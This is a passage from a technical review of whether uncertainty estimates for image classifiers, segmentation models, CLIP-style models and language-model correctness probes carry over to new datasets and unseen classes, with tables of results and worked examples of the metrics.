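where $\ell(x)$ is the classification loss on the image. The second term treats $\ell(x)$ as a fixed number, so the classifier can't reduce that term by changing its own loss to match the prediction. If the loss is 0.2 on a sharp photograph of a dog and 2.5 on a blurry one, a head that outputs 0.3 and 1.5 adds 0.01 and 1.00 to the total. After training, the head needs only an embedding, so it can produce a value for a fox too.

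The URL version had to stop training early because the two tasks pulled the shared layers in conflicting directions. Kirchhof and colleagues blocked the head's gradients, the signals that determine how earlier layers change, so the head learns from the embeddings without altering them. Adding the head therefore can't reduce the classifier's accuracy, and the head can finish training.

Because the classifier was frozen, the researchers could also compute each embedding once and store it. This cut the time to train a head for a large vision transformer from 18 days to under two and a half hours on one graphics processor.

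They also stopped requiring the head to match the size of the loss, which would change if a user switched to a different loss function. The head now only has to put images in the right order. For a pair of images, it minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; m - s\,(u(x_1) - u(x_2))\big),$$

where $s$ is 1 if the classifier has the higher loss on $x_1$ and −1 otherwise, and the margin $m$ is 0.1. Suppose the blurry dog gets a u(x) of 0.30 and the sharp one 0.25. The order is right, but the gap is 0.05 short of the margin, so the penalty is 0.05. If the two values were swapped, it would be 0.15. (The paper prints a plus sign before $s$ and puts $m$ at the end, which would reward the wrong order. The formula above follows the paper's description in words.)

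### Twelve new datasets

Kirchhof and colleagues trained the head on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. They then computed R-AUROC on twelve other datasets without further training. The last column of the table uses the entropy of the classifier's probabilities over all 21,000 classes in place of the head.

| Dataset | Head | Classifier entropy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k (training dataset) | 0.791 | 0.798 |
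| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.758 | 0.808 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 0.740 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.739 | 0.716 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.706 | 0.696 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.691 | 0.697 |
| Oxford Flowers | 0.659 | 0.679 |
| Textures | 0.649 | 0.610 |
| CUB (birds) | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Stanford Online Products | 0.607 | 0.591 |
| CARS196 | 0.589 | 0.554 |
| Treeversity (trees) | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.495 | 0.524 |

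The head did better than guessing on eleven of the twelve. The exception was house numbers, where a neighbour counts as right only if it shows the same digit. Learning which photographs of objects are hard to classify probably doesn't help much in predicting which digits are hard to tell apart, such as a 3 that looks like an 8.

The average score on the birds, cars and products from URL is 0.61. This is higher than the best URL score of 0.57, but lower than the 0.68 of the network trained on the test classes. The changes to the training method raised the average by 0.021, less than the variation between training runs. The larger training set added another 0.028, about twice the variation. Changing the size of the head had almost no effect, so further gains seem more likely to come from the training images than from the head.

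The scores are probably less inflated than URL's, because Kirchhof and colleagues used the same default settings throughout and didn't look at the test data until they wrote the paper. URL chose each model's settings by its R-AUROC on classes from the new datasets.

They also tried the head in an image search on Oxford Pets. The nearest neighbour showed the wrong breed for 22.8% of the photographs. Refusing the most uncertain 10% of queries reduced this to 19.6%. A perfect ranking would have reduced it to about 14%, so the head achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. Also removing the most uncertain 10% of images from the searchable collection lowered the error to 16.3%. This helps when a sharp photograph's nearest neighbour is a badly blurred one of another breed. However, the researchers picked the 10% separately within each breed, which requires labels that a user with new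 data might not have.

### Overlap between training and test classes

Across the twelve new datasets, the head averages 0.652 and the classifier's entropy 0.648, and their scores put the datasets in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.99). Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the head works on datasets similar enough to ImageNet-21k for the classifier to be informative too. The head's advantage is mainly practical, since it has under a million parameters, compared with 17 million in the classifier's final layer.

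ImageNet-21k has so many classes that it covers much of what the new datasets contain. It includes cats, dogs and trucks, which are also in CIFAR-10, and many of the breeds in Oxford Pets. Since the network has already seen most of these classes in other photographs, a good R-AUROC on the new datasets is evidence that uncertainty carries over to a new source, but only weak evidence that it carries over to unseen classes.

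The entropy results don't prove that the classes overlap, though. A classifier with thousands of animal classes but none for foxes might still spread its probabilities more widely for a blurry fox than for a sharp one, and its entropy would then rank the foxes correctly. A better test would be to remove all foxes, wolves and dogs from ImageNet-21k, train the classifier and the head on the rest, and compare their R-AUROC on photographs of those animals with that of versions trained on the full dataset. Any difference would come from the classes, because the test photographs would be the same.

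### No higher on new datasets than on old ones

Kirchhof and colleagues also found that u(x) was no higher on birds, cars and products than on the images from ImageNet-21k (AUROC 0.503). They conclude that the head measures aleatoric uncertainty and almost no epistemic uncertainty. They see this as an advantage, because every image in a new dataset would have high epistemic uncertainty, which would hide the differences between clear and ambiguous images.

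Users therefore can't rely on the head to detect an unfamiliar dataset. If a system built for dogs and cats receives sharp photographs of foxes, the head will probably assign them low uncertainty.

It is less clear that the head measures only aleatoric uncertainty. Product and car photographs are often clearer than ordinary ones, which would lower their u(x), but unfamiliar classes could have raised it by a similar amount. The model may also have had little epistemic uncertainty about the classes if ImageNet-21k covered most of them. The wine experiment by Wizgall and colleagues suggests that telling datasets apart is a poor test of epistemic uncertainty.

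Epistemic uncertainty also doesn't necessarily lower R-AUROC. Adding the same amount to every new image's uncertainty leaves R-AUROC unchanged. Adding amounts that differ between images could even raise it, since a network may recognize some species of gull much better than others and R-AUROC takes the resulting errors into account.

The head doesn't react to new datasets, possibly because it learns from the classifier's losses on the same images the classifier trained on. After training, the remaining loss on those images probably comes mostly from ambiguous ones, so the head gets few examples of errors caused by unfamiliarity.

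The evidence that the head responds to ambiguity is better. Its values rose when the researchers damaged images, and the values also agreed with human judgements. In an earlier project, people had relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, giving some of them several labels or none. The head separated these images from single-label ones with an AUROC of 0.701. However, all of ImageNet's classes appear in ImageNet-21k, so this result concerns known classes. Some of the agreement could also come from images that have several labels because they show several objects, rather than because they are unclear.

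### From photographs to satellite images

Satellite images differ from ordinary photographs far more than pictures of birds or cars do. Kondylatos and colleagues used the same method to train heads on BigEarthNet, which has satellite images of Europe at 10 metres per pixel, and on Flair, which has aerial images of France at 20 centimetres per pixel. They compared these heads with the ImageNet heads that Kirchhof and colleagues had released.

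For images with several classes, the lenient, strict and graded matches all depend on $c \cdot c^*$, the number of classes an image shares with its nearest neighbour. Here $c$ is a list with a 1 for each class in the image and a 0 for every other class, $c^*$ is the corresponding list for the neighbour, and $|c|$ is the number of classes in the image. A lenient match requires at least one shared class ($c \cdot c^* > 0$), a strict match requires the neighbour to have all of the image's classes ($c \cdot c^* = |c|$), and a graded match is the fraction of the image's classes that the neighbour also has ($c \cdot c^* / |c|$).

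For datasets that label every pixel, one of their measures compares how much of each image a class covers. If $p_k$ and $p^*_k$ are the shares of class $k$ in the two images, the match is

$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \big(\sqrt{p_k} - \sqrt{p^*_k}\big)^2}.$$

For example, if one image is 64% sea and 36% land and its neighbour is 36% sea and 64% land, the match is 0.8, wherever the land is. To account for position, the researchers divide both images into a 3×3 grid. They either check whether corresponding cells have the same most common class, or apply the formula to each pair of cells and average the results.

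The coefficient of predictive ability then measures how well u(x) predicts these graded matches. It is a weighted average of AUROCs, one for each possible cut-off that turns the graded matches into yes-or-no outcomes.

The ImageNet heads mostly did worse than guessing, but the embeddings from the ImageNet networks found matching neighbours about as often as those from the satellite and aerial networks. Kondylatos and colleagues therefore attribute the poor results to the heads, which had learned to predict the loss on pictures of objects such as cats, not of the Earth's surface. This is plausible, but the ImageNet models differed from the satellite and aerial models in both the network and the head. Training a head for the ImageNet network on satellite images would show whether the head alone was responsible.

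Heads trained on satellite or aerial images transferred much better within that domain. Those trained on images of France did best on tree species in Chile and New Zealand, and heads trained on images of land did about as well on floating debris at sea as on other new datasets. The training labels described land cover and did not include tree species or marine debris, so these results are some of the better evidence for transfer to unseen classes.

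But the ranking was far from perfect even on BigEarthNet's own test images, where the strict scores were between 0.61 and 0.66. Larger networks found more matching neighbours but had lower scores, perhaps because their remaining errors were harder to predict.

Ground resolution clearly affected how well the uncertainty estimates carried over. Kondylatos and colleagues shrank the BigEarthNet images from 120 pixels across to 60, 30 and 16, and trained a network and a head at each size. The heads trained on full-size images did best on datasets with finer detail. Taken alone, this result may simply mean that better classifiers produce better heads, since the classifiers' F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, fell from 74% to 60% as the images shrank.

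The researchers then shrank Flair's test images instead. At an eighth of the original size, the heads trained on full-size images had lost their advantage, and on even smaller images, the heads trained at low resolution did better despite their weaker classifiers. So the match between training and test resolution matters apart from classifier quality, and a user should look for a head trained at a resolution similar to that of their own images.

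### Known classes in new segmentation data

Several studies from 2026 measure transfer with metrics other than R-AUROC. Their numbers aren't comparable with the ones above, but they help to show which changes in the data cause problems. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) kept the classes the same, training a network to mark blood vessels in retinal photographs and testing it on two collections from other sources, one of which consists of photographs of children's retinas. Every pixel is either vessel or background, so AUROC for errors applies to all three collections. The Dice score in the table measures the overlap between the marked and true vessels, where 1 is a perfect match.

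| Dataset | Dice score | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| DRIVE (same source as the training data) | 0.791 | 0.850 |
| STARE | 0.727 | 0.846 |
| CHASE_DB1 (children) | 0.726 | 0.835 |

The network made more mistakes on the new collections, but u(x) ranked them almost as well. One likely reason is that segmentation errors concentrate at the edges of vessels and on very thin vessels, where predictions are also less certain. That pattern should hold for retinas photographed anywhere, but it would help less in ranking whole photographs of foxes.

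The exact differences mean little, because each test set has only 20 to 28 images and the scores vary between experiments. For the same dropout method on DRIVE, Maganti reports 0.722 in one table and 0.838 in another. Maganti also doesn't say which uncertainty method produced the cross-dataset results. A new image source can still lower the scores. When Maganti added slight noise and blur to the DRIVE images, the AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.648, a far larger drop than on either new collection.

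Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026), in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*, report a much worse result. They added uncertainty estimates to SAM2, a model that outlines whatever object a user clicks on. SAM2 doesn't name the object, so its outline of a fox can be right even if the training data had no foxes. They trained the uncertainty estimates on one video dataset and tested them on 23 other datasets, including ones of city streets, X-rayed luggage and underwater rubbish.

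Their measure, PAvPU, is the share of predictions that are either right with u(x) below a threshold or wrong with u(x) above it. It fell from 86.9% on the training dataset to 55.4% on the new ones, and the researchers put the score of a random estimate at about 50%. They then trained the model on images with altered colours and distorted shapes, chosen to be as difficult as possible. This raised the score on the new datasets to 63.7% but lowered it on the training dataset to 81.6%.

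PAvPU depends on the overall level of u(x) as well as on how u(x) ranks the predictions. Suppose 90 of 100 predictions are right. If every u(x) is below the threshold, the score is 90%. Adding a constant that lifts every u(x) above the threshold reduces the score to 10% without changing the ranking. This may explain why the first model's scores on individual datasets ranged from 9% to 99.7%. The researchers acknowledge the sensitivity to thresholds and report that the improved model reached an AUROC of 0.81 for detecting errors in individual pixels on the new data.

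So the two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a ranking may still hold on a new dataset even when a fixed threshold stops working.

### New classes and new sources on the same ships

These segmentation studies don't show what happens when only the classes change. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) tested both a change of dataset and a change of classes on radar images of ships. They used two datasets, FUSARShip, with about 1.5 metres per pixel, and OpenSARShip, with about 20. Both include cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. They put small classifiers on top of six frozen pretrained networks and tested each classifier on the dataset it was trained on and on the other one. They then removed one class at a time from the training data.

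The table shows results for Prithvi, one of the six networks, where u(x) is the distance from an embedding to the nearest class average.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Errors on known classes, FUSARShip | 0.48 |
| Errors after moving from FUSARShip to OpenSARShip | 0.76 |
| Errors after moving from OpenSARShip to FUSARShip | 0.45 |
| Telling unseen tankers from known ships, FUSARShip | 0.88 |

The distance detected unseen tankers well but was useless for finding ordinary errors in the same dataset. After the move, it worked for errors in one direction and failed in the other. In the failing case, the classifier labelled almost every ship as cargo, so its errors were the tankers and fishing boats, and the AUROC measured only whether those ships lay farther from the class averages than cargo ships did. When a classifier fails this badly, AUROC for errors no longer measures how well the distance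 identifies difficult images.

The 0.88 is the best result among the six networks and both datasets, so users should generally expect worse. For unseen tankers in OpenSARShip, no network did better than 0.48 with this score. One minus the top class probability was also unreliable. On FUSARShip, even the best network reached only 0.43 for unseen tankers, so the classifier tended to be more confident about them than about ships from its training classes. Variation under dropout scored near 0.5 almost everywhere, but Awais and colleagues applied dropout only in the small classifier, so this is a weak test of the method.

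### Models that take class names as text

For CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, "fox" need not be an unseen class, because a user can add a class by writing another phrase, without further training. CLIP turns images and phrases into embeddings. To classify a photograph, a user writes phrases such as "a photo of a fox" and "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the image's. A photograph of a fox then has a right answer that the model can give, so calibration error, AUROC for errors and the other standard tests apply again.

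The problem returns if "fox" isn't on the user's list, because the probabilities still add up to 1 over the phrases that are. The probabilities also depend on what else is listed. If "fox" and "dog" match a photograph equally well and are the only phrases on the list, each gets 0.5. Adding "wolf" with the same similarity reduces each to a third. A model that is well calibrated on one list of classes may therefore be poorly calibrated on another.

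Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *GeoFlowVLM*, tested whether uncertainty estimates for such models carry over to new datasets. They fitted several estimates to the embeddings of a million images and captions, once for CLIP and once for SigLIP, a similar model. Their own method learns how common each combination of image and text is. For classification, it uses

$$u(x) = -\log p(\text{image}) - \log p(\text{predicted class} \mid \text{image}),$$

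which is high if the image is unusual, or if images like it rarely go with the predicted label.

The researchers removed the 90% of images with the highest estimated uncertainty, u(x), from five new datasets and measured accuracy on the rest. On ObjectNet, a test set of images that differ strongly from ordinary photographs, the new method reached 85% with CLIP and 83% with SigLIP. An older method, ProbVLM, reached 73% and 67%. With SigLIP, ProbVLM's accuracy on ObjectNet tended to fall as the researchers removed more images, so its uncertainty estimates tended to be higher for images that were classified correctly. On Food-101, however, ProbVLM did better than the new method with both models.

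A second experiment resembles R-AUROC. The researchers used captions of birds and flowers to search for images, and counted a result as correct if it showed the same class. They sorted the searches into ten groups by a separate estimate of ambiguity and checked whether Recall@1 fell from one group to the next. For flowers, the new method had a rank correlation between group and Recall@1 of −0.98 with CLIP and −0.99 with SigLIP, where −1 is ideal. AsymVLM, another method, had −0.98 with SigLIP but +0.66 with CLIP, so a method fitted to the same million pairs can work with one model and fail with another.

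Nautiyal and colleagues call this a test of calibration, but it only measures whether the groups are in the right order. A good score is also easier to get on this test than on R-AUROC. If Recall@1 fell by one point per group, from 62% to 53%, the correlation would be a perfect −1, but the AUROC for detecting wrong results would be only about 0.53.

### What "unseen" can mean after training on the web

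An evaluator can check whether a class is on ImageNet's list of labels. CLIP's training data have no such list, and the captions probably mention foxes, most species of birds and many car models. An "unseen" class could then be one with no pictures in the training data, one with pictures but no captions naming it, or only one that the user has not listed. How much the model could have learned about the class differs between these cases, and outsiders usually can't tell which one applies.

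Fitting an estimate to a smaller collection doesn't show which images the pretrained model was trained on. Nautiyal and colleagues note that their estimate measures how unusual an image is relative to the million pairs they used, because CLIP's training data are unavailable. It could rate a rare orchid as unusual even if CLIP had been trained on thousands of pictures of it. Similarly, in the ship experiment, Awais and colleagues removed tankers from the classifier's training data, but the underlying pretrained networks may have been trained on radar images that included them.

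R-AUROC can't reveal any of this, because it uses only the embeddings, u(x) and the labels of the test images. Kirchhof considers it an advantage that nobody needs to know the classes at training time. But the measure also gives a valid-looking score when every class was in the training data, so anyone who reports it as evidence about unseen classes has to show separately that they were unseen. They could train a network from scratch on data without those classes, or use classes that didn't exist when the developers collected the data, such as newly released products. Removing the classes gives the clearer comparison, since the same network can be trained with and without them, but training the largest models this way is barely affordable.

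## Does uncertainty learned on some texts carry over to others in language models?

Language models write their answers instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, so a model can answer "fox" when given a description of an animal with orange fur and a bushy tail, even if nobody put that word on a list. Any dataset of questions with reference answers therefore contains some that the model can get right and some that it can get wrong, and researchers can compute AUROC for errors on all of them. Grading is harder than it is for a classifier, whose answer either matches the recorded label or doesn't, because a language model can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris".

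### Grading free-form answers

A correctness function compares a model's answer with a reference answer and returns a grade, usually between 0 and 1. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) used four such functions. To check the grades, one of the researchers picked the better answer in each of 50 pairs per dataset. The last three columns give the share of pairs on which the function agreed with the researcher's choice minus the share on which it disagreed.

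| Correctness function | What it checks | SciQ (science questions) | TriviaQA | XSum (news summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the texts are identical | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| ROUGE-L | How many words the texts share in the same order | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| AlignScore | Whether a small language model finds the texts factually consistent | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Model as judge | What grade GPT-5 gives the answer | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

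Every measure except exact match does well on short answers, but none does well on summaries. Word overlap can also go wrong on short answers. If the reference is "Paris", then "The capital is Paris" gets a ROUGE-L of 0.40 and "The capital is not Paris" gets 0.33. Both would count as correct under the 0.3 threshold used by a well-known method for language models.

AUROC needs answers that are either right or wrong. For grades in between, Stacey and colleagues use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). The evaluator rejects the most uncertain answers first and plots the average grade of the rest, much like a risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve is then rescaled:

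$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{unc}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{rnd}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{rnd}}}.$$

The three areas come from rejecting answers in order of u(x), in random order, and in the ideal order. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random ranking scores 0, and a ranking that tends to reject good answers first scores below 0.

Suppose four answers, from the most to the least certain, have grades of 1, 0, 1 and 0. As the evaluator rejects answers, starting with the least certain, the average grade of the rest is 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 1, which averages 0.67. The ideal order gives 0.79 and a random one 0.5, so the PRR is (0.67 − 0.5)/(0.79 − 0.5), or about 0.57. For answers that are simply right or wrong, PRR is roughly twice the AUROC minus 1, so a PRR of 0.6 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.8.

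### Probes at five distances

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. A probe is a small network that uses these hidden states, or other internal signals, to predict whether the model's answer is correct. It is the counterpart of the loss-prediction head for images.

Stacey and colleagues trained over 2,000 probes in a framework they call ProbeDrift. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which have 8 and 9 billion parameters. They tested the probes on three datasets with short answers, averaging two words, and three with long answers, averaging 37. Each probe had 1,800 training examples, which came from one of five sources:

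- the test dataset itself;
- nine other datasets, covering both questions and summaries;
- one other dataset for the same task, such as medical questions for a probe tested on trivia;
- several datasets for a different task, such as summaries for a probe tested on questions;
- one dataset for a different task.

The table shows PRR for Llama, with AlignScore as the correctness function. The simple probe is a small network whose input is the average hidden state of the answer's tokens. The hybrid combines a different probe with the sequence probability, which is the probability the language model assigned to its whole answer. Sequence probability needs no training, so its score is the same in every column.

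| Method and answers | Same dataset | Nine others | One, same task | Several, different task | One, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe, middle layer, short | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Simple probe, last layer, short | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Best hybrid on nearby data, short | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Sequence probability, short | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
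| Simple probe, middle layer, long | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Sequence probability, long | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the simple probe beats sequence probability only when it is trained on the dataset it is tested on. Of the eleven probes and hybrids compared, only the hybrid in the table ever beat sequence probability on new short-answer data, and only with Llama and a training set of nine other datasets. One test on new data isn't enough, because that hybrid's score falls from 0.59 to −0.14 when all its training data come from a single dataset. On long answers, most probes perform close to chance on new data.

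The scores don't fall steadily from left to right. Several summary datasets were better training data for the simple probe on short questions than one set of medical questions was, so variety in the training data may matter as much as similarity. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that answer length, difficulty and subject change together in their tests. Most of their results come from one training run. When they repeated a smaller version of the test five times, the simple probe averaged 0.22 on a different task, compared with 0.30 in the original run.

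The hidden states of new answers still contain information about correctness, because linear probes trained on each dataset separately can still predict it, but the information is represented differently across datasets. A simple linear model's predictions for SciQ answers had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the grades when it was trained on SciQ, and 0.25 when it was trained on summaries. For PubmedQA, which has long answers to medical research questions, the correlation fell from 0.35 to −0.09.

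### Choices that matter only on new data

The choice of layer matters little on the training dataset but more after a change of task. Across six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the middle layer gave an average PRR of 0.59 on the training dataset and the last layer 0.55. After a change of task, these fell to 0.20 and 0.05. Averaging the hidden states over the whole answer instead of using only its last token made a similar difference. It gave a PRR of 0.59 rather than 0.57 on the training dataset, and 0.20 rather than 0.08 after a change of task.

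A developer who compared these options only on familiar data would see almost no reason to prefer one over another. More elaborate probes didn't help much. Quadrupling the training data raised the simple probe's score on a new task only from 0.30 to 0.32.

Stacey and colleagues also built a hybrid of the probe and sequence probability that relies less on the probe as an input gets farther from the training data. The weights depend on $R$, the fraction of training examples with a smaller Mahalanobis distance than the input. Sequence probability gets a weight of $R + 0.5$, up to a maximum of 1, and the probe gets the rest, so the probe has no influence beyond the median distance. For example, an input closer than 80% of the training examples has an $R$ of 0.2, which gives sequence probability a weight of 0.7 and the probe 0.3.

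For Llama's short answers, this hybrid scores 0.66 on familiar data, 0.61 on nearby data and 0.57 everywhere else, which is just the score of sequence probability. Distance helps here to decide when to stop trusting the probe, which is closer to OOD detection than to estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong. The method doesn't help on long answers, where sequence probability doesn't work either.

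### How the grader changes the verdict

The same probes score higher on new data when GPT-5 is the judge. On short answers, the simple probe trained on AlignScore grades scored 0.48 on several datasets from a different task, compared with 0.35 when AlignScore did the grading. The effect is much larger on PubmedQA when the training grades change too.

| Grades used in training | Grades used in testing | Same dataset | Nine others | Several, different task |
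|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Uncertainty appears to carry over fairly well to long medical answers when GPT-5 is the grader throughout, but mostly doesn't when AlignScore is. The third row shows that the two graders' scores differ on which answers are good, since a probe trained on GPT-5's grades is worse than guessing at predicting AlignScore's, even on the same dataset.

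One reason may be that AlignScore gives low grades to a bare "yes" or "no", so a probe could appear to recognise wrong answers when it has only learned to recognise short ones. The human check slightly favours GPT-5 on summaries, but it covered no PubmedQA answers, and 50 pairs are too few to show which grader is better, so I would not trust either one alone here.

Results on long answers that hold under only one of them are weak evidence either way.

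Differences in testing also help explain why earlier papers disagreed about probes. Stacey and colleagues reviewed thirteen papers that had tested probes on new data, and no two used the same combination of test datasets. Seven reported that their method beat every baseline on new data, but four of these hadn't included a baseline that uses the model's output probabilities, such as sequence probability.

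One of the positive results came from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), which trained probes to flag invented names and other details in long texts. These probes also worked on text written by other language models. When Stacey and colleagues retested them, the probes scored 0.38 on short answers and −0.02 on long ones. But the retest treated each answer as a single detail, which the probes weren't built for.

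Learned uncertainty estimates seem to carry over more easily to another model than to another dataset. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether other models' answers were correct, and its predictions carried over better between model families than between datasets. Some transfer also occurs between very different kinds of text. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025), a probe trained only on computer code could detect false statements in ordinary prose, but its probabilities were much less accurate there.

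### Whether uncertainty has a ground truth

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of grader. Nobody can observe how uncertain a model should be about an answer, so researchers test uncertainty against correctness. But correctness has no fixed standard for open-ended text, so Chen and colleagues compare this testing to calibrating a spring scale with a rubber band.

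They also object to what most methods measure. Semantic entropy, for example, measures how consistent a model's answers are. It samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If seven of ten samples say "Paris" and three say "Lyon", the entropy is 0.88 bits. If all ten say "Lyon", the entropy is zero, even if the correct answer is "Paris".

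Methods also differ in which questions they rate most uncertain. For each of three methods, Chen and colleagues took the 10% of questions it rated most uncertain. Any two of these lists shared only about 15% to 37% of their questions, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Much of their argument about grading comes from *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which varied the similarity threshold above which an answer counts as correct. On one dataset, the same uncertainty method could rank first or last depending on the threshold. The paper also found that language models used as judges disagreed with each other, and that a single judge could give a different verdict when asked again.

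These are two separate problems, and the first is less serious than it sounds. As with classifiers, a large set of right and wrong answers can show whether a score ranks questions by their chance of error. Random grading mistakes don't change the ideal ranking. If the true chance of error is $\phi$ and the grader gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$, whatever the answer, the observed chance of error is

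$$e + (1 - 2e)\,\phi.$$

The measured error rate rises with the true rate $\phi$ as long as the grader's error rate $e$ is below one half. With a grader that is wrong 15% of the time, true error rates of 0.1 and 0.4 are measured as 0.22 and 0.43, so their order is preserved. But random grading mistakes bring the scores of different methods closer together, which makes it easier to mistake noise for a difference between them.

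Biased grading mistakes are worse because they can reverse which answers appear more likely to be wrong. Suppose the grader marks half of all correct one-word answers as wrong. One-word answers with a true error rate of 0.1 then appear to have a rate of 0.55, and a method loses points for correctly assigning them lower uncertainty than longer answers with an error rate of 0.4. Changing the grading threshold can have a similar effect because it changes which answers count as right.

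Some researchers would reply that uncertainty should describe what the model believes, so a model that firmly believes something false should report high confidence. Chen and colleagues agree that this is useful for studying models, but not for protecting users, who need a warning when an answer is wrong. They seem right about anyone deciding whether to rely on an answer. Such a user cares about correctness itself, not as a stand-in for some truer quantity, so the practical task is to grade correctness well.

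Liu and colleagues take multiple-choice questions and treat each option as if the model had written it, so the correct grade is known in advance, but a model might never write those options itself. Chen and colleagues recommend testing first on tasks with checkable answers, such as code that either runs correctly or doesn't. They also recommend counting how many errors a method catches while raising false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of correct answers, because AUROC can be high even when the method misses the most confident mistakes.

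Their other main recommendation is to train uncertainty estimates on correctness labels. They give the simple probe from ProbeDrift as an example of the right approach, yet on new short-answer data it did worse than sequence probability, which uses no labels. An estimate trained on labels learns to track correctness on its training data, but it can fail to do so on other data.

### Questions with several right answers

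Correctness and uncertainty can come apart when a question has more than one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, use the example of naming one essential component of the fire triangle, where heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. They estimated a reference distribution $p^*$ from how often Wikipedia states each fact, which gave 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. If the model's distribution over answers is $p$, its expected log loss splits into

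$$\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ is from $p^*$. The second part is the regret under log loss. The table compares two invented models on this question.

| Probabilities for heat, fuel, oxygen | Entropy of the model's answers | Epistemic uncertainty | Chance of a wrong answer |
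|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.004 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.11 | 1.86 | 0 |

Entropy ranks the two models in the opposite order to their epistemic uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score computed only from $p$ can avoid this. For any $p$ over $K$ answers, the true distribution might equal $p$, so that the epistemic part is zero. But the only right answer might also be the one with the lowest probability under $p$. That probability is at most $1/K$, so the epistemic part would be at least $\log K$. Entropy works well when every question has a single right answer, because a good model is then usually confident only when it is right.

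Their experiments fit the theory. The researchers measured how often a score ranked two questions in the order of their epistemic uncertainty, where 0.5 is chance. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 across six models, but on a dataset of questions with several answers, it scored between 0.52 and 0.59. An ensemble of three language models fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.5, and probes also fell.

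However, most people who ask for one component of the fire triangle don't care whether the model says "fuel" 36% or 98% of the time, and neither model in the table ever gives a wrong answer. The experiments show that the scores fail to measure how well a model matches the frequencies in Wikipedia. The scores could still be able to detect wrong answers.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested that directly. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several right answers, and one too vague to answer without more details. The table gives the average PRR over five language models for four of their sixteen methods.

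| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The methods get worse at finding wrong answers when questions have several correct answers, but they remain well above chance. If four answers are equally good, a model may give each a probability of 0.25, and a correct answer then gets the same sequence probability as a random guess among four candidates. *MAQA* (2024), the dataset from which Goloburda and colleagues built their questions, had already shown lower AUROC on questions with several answers.

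Vague questions cause the opposite error. The models almost never asked for clarification but picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so their uncertainty was lower than on ordinary wrong answers. The grader counted every such answer as an error, much as some image tests count every answer about a fox as an error. The scores in the last column therefore depend on the share of vague questions.

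Two other papers suggest measuring the vagueness separately. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes estimating it from the plausible readings of a question, without generating answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that information about ambiguity helps predict errors, but its method needs training questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear, which a new dataset may not have.

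### Stated confidence on new tasks

A user can also ask a language model how confident it is. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced an early version of this method, which shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and measures the probability the model assigns to the word "True". They found that larger models were better calibrated, which encouraged hopes that the problem would fade as models grew.

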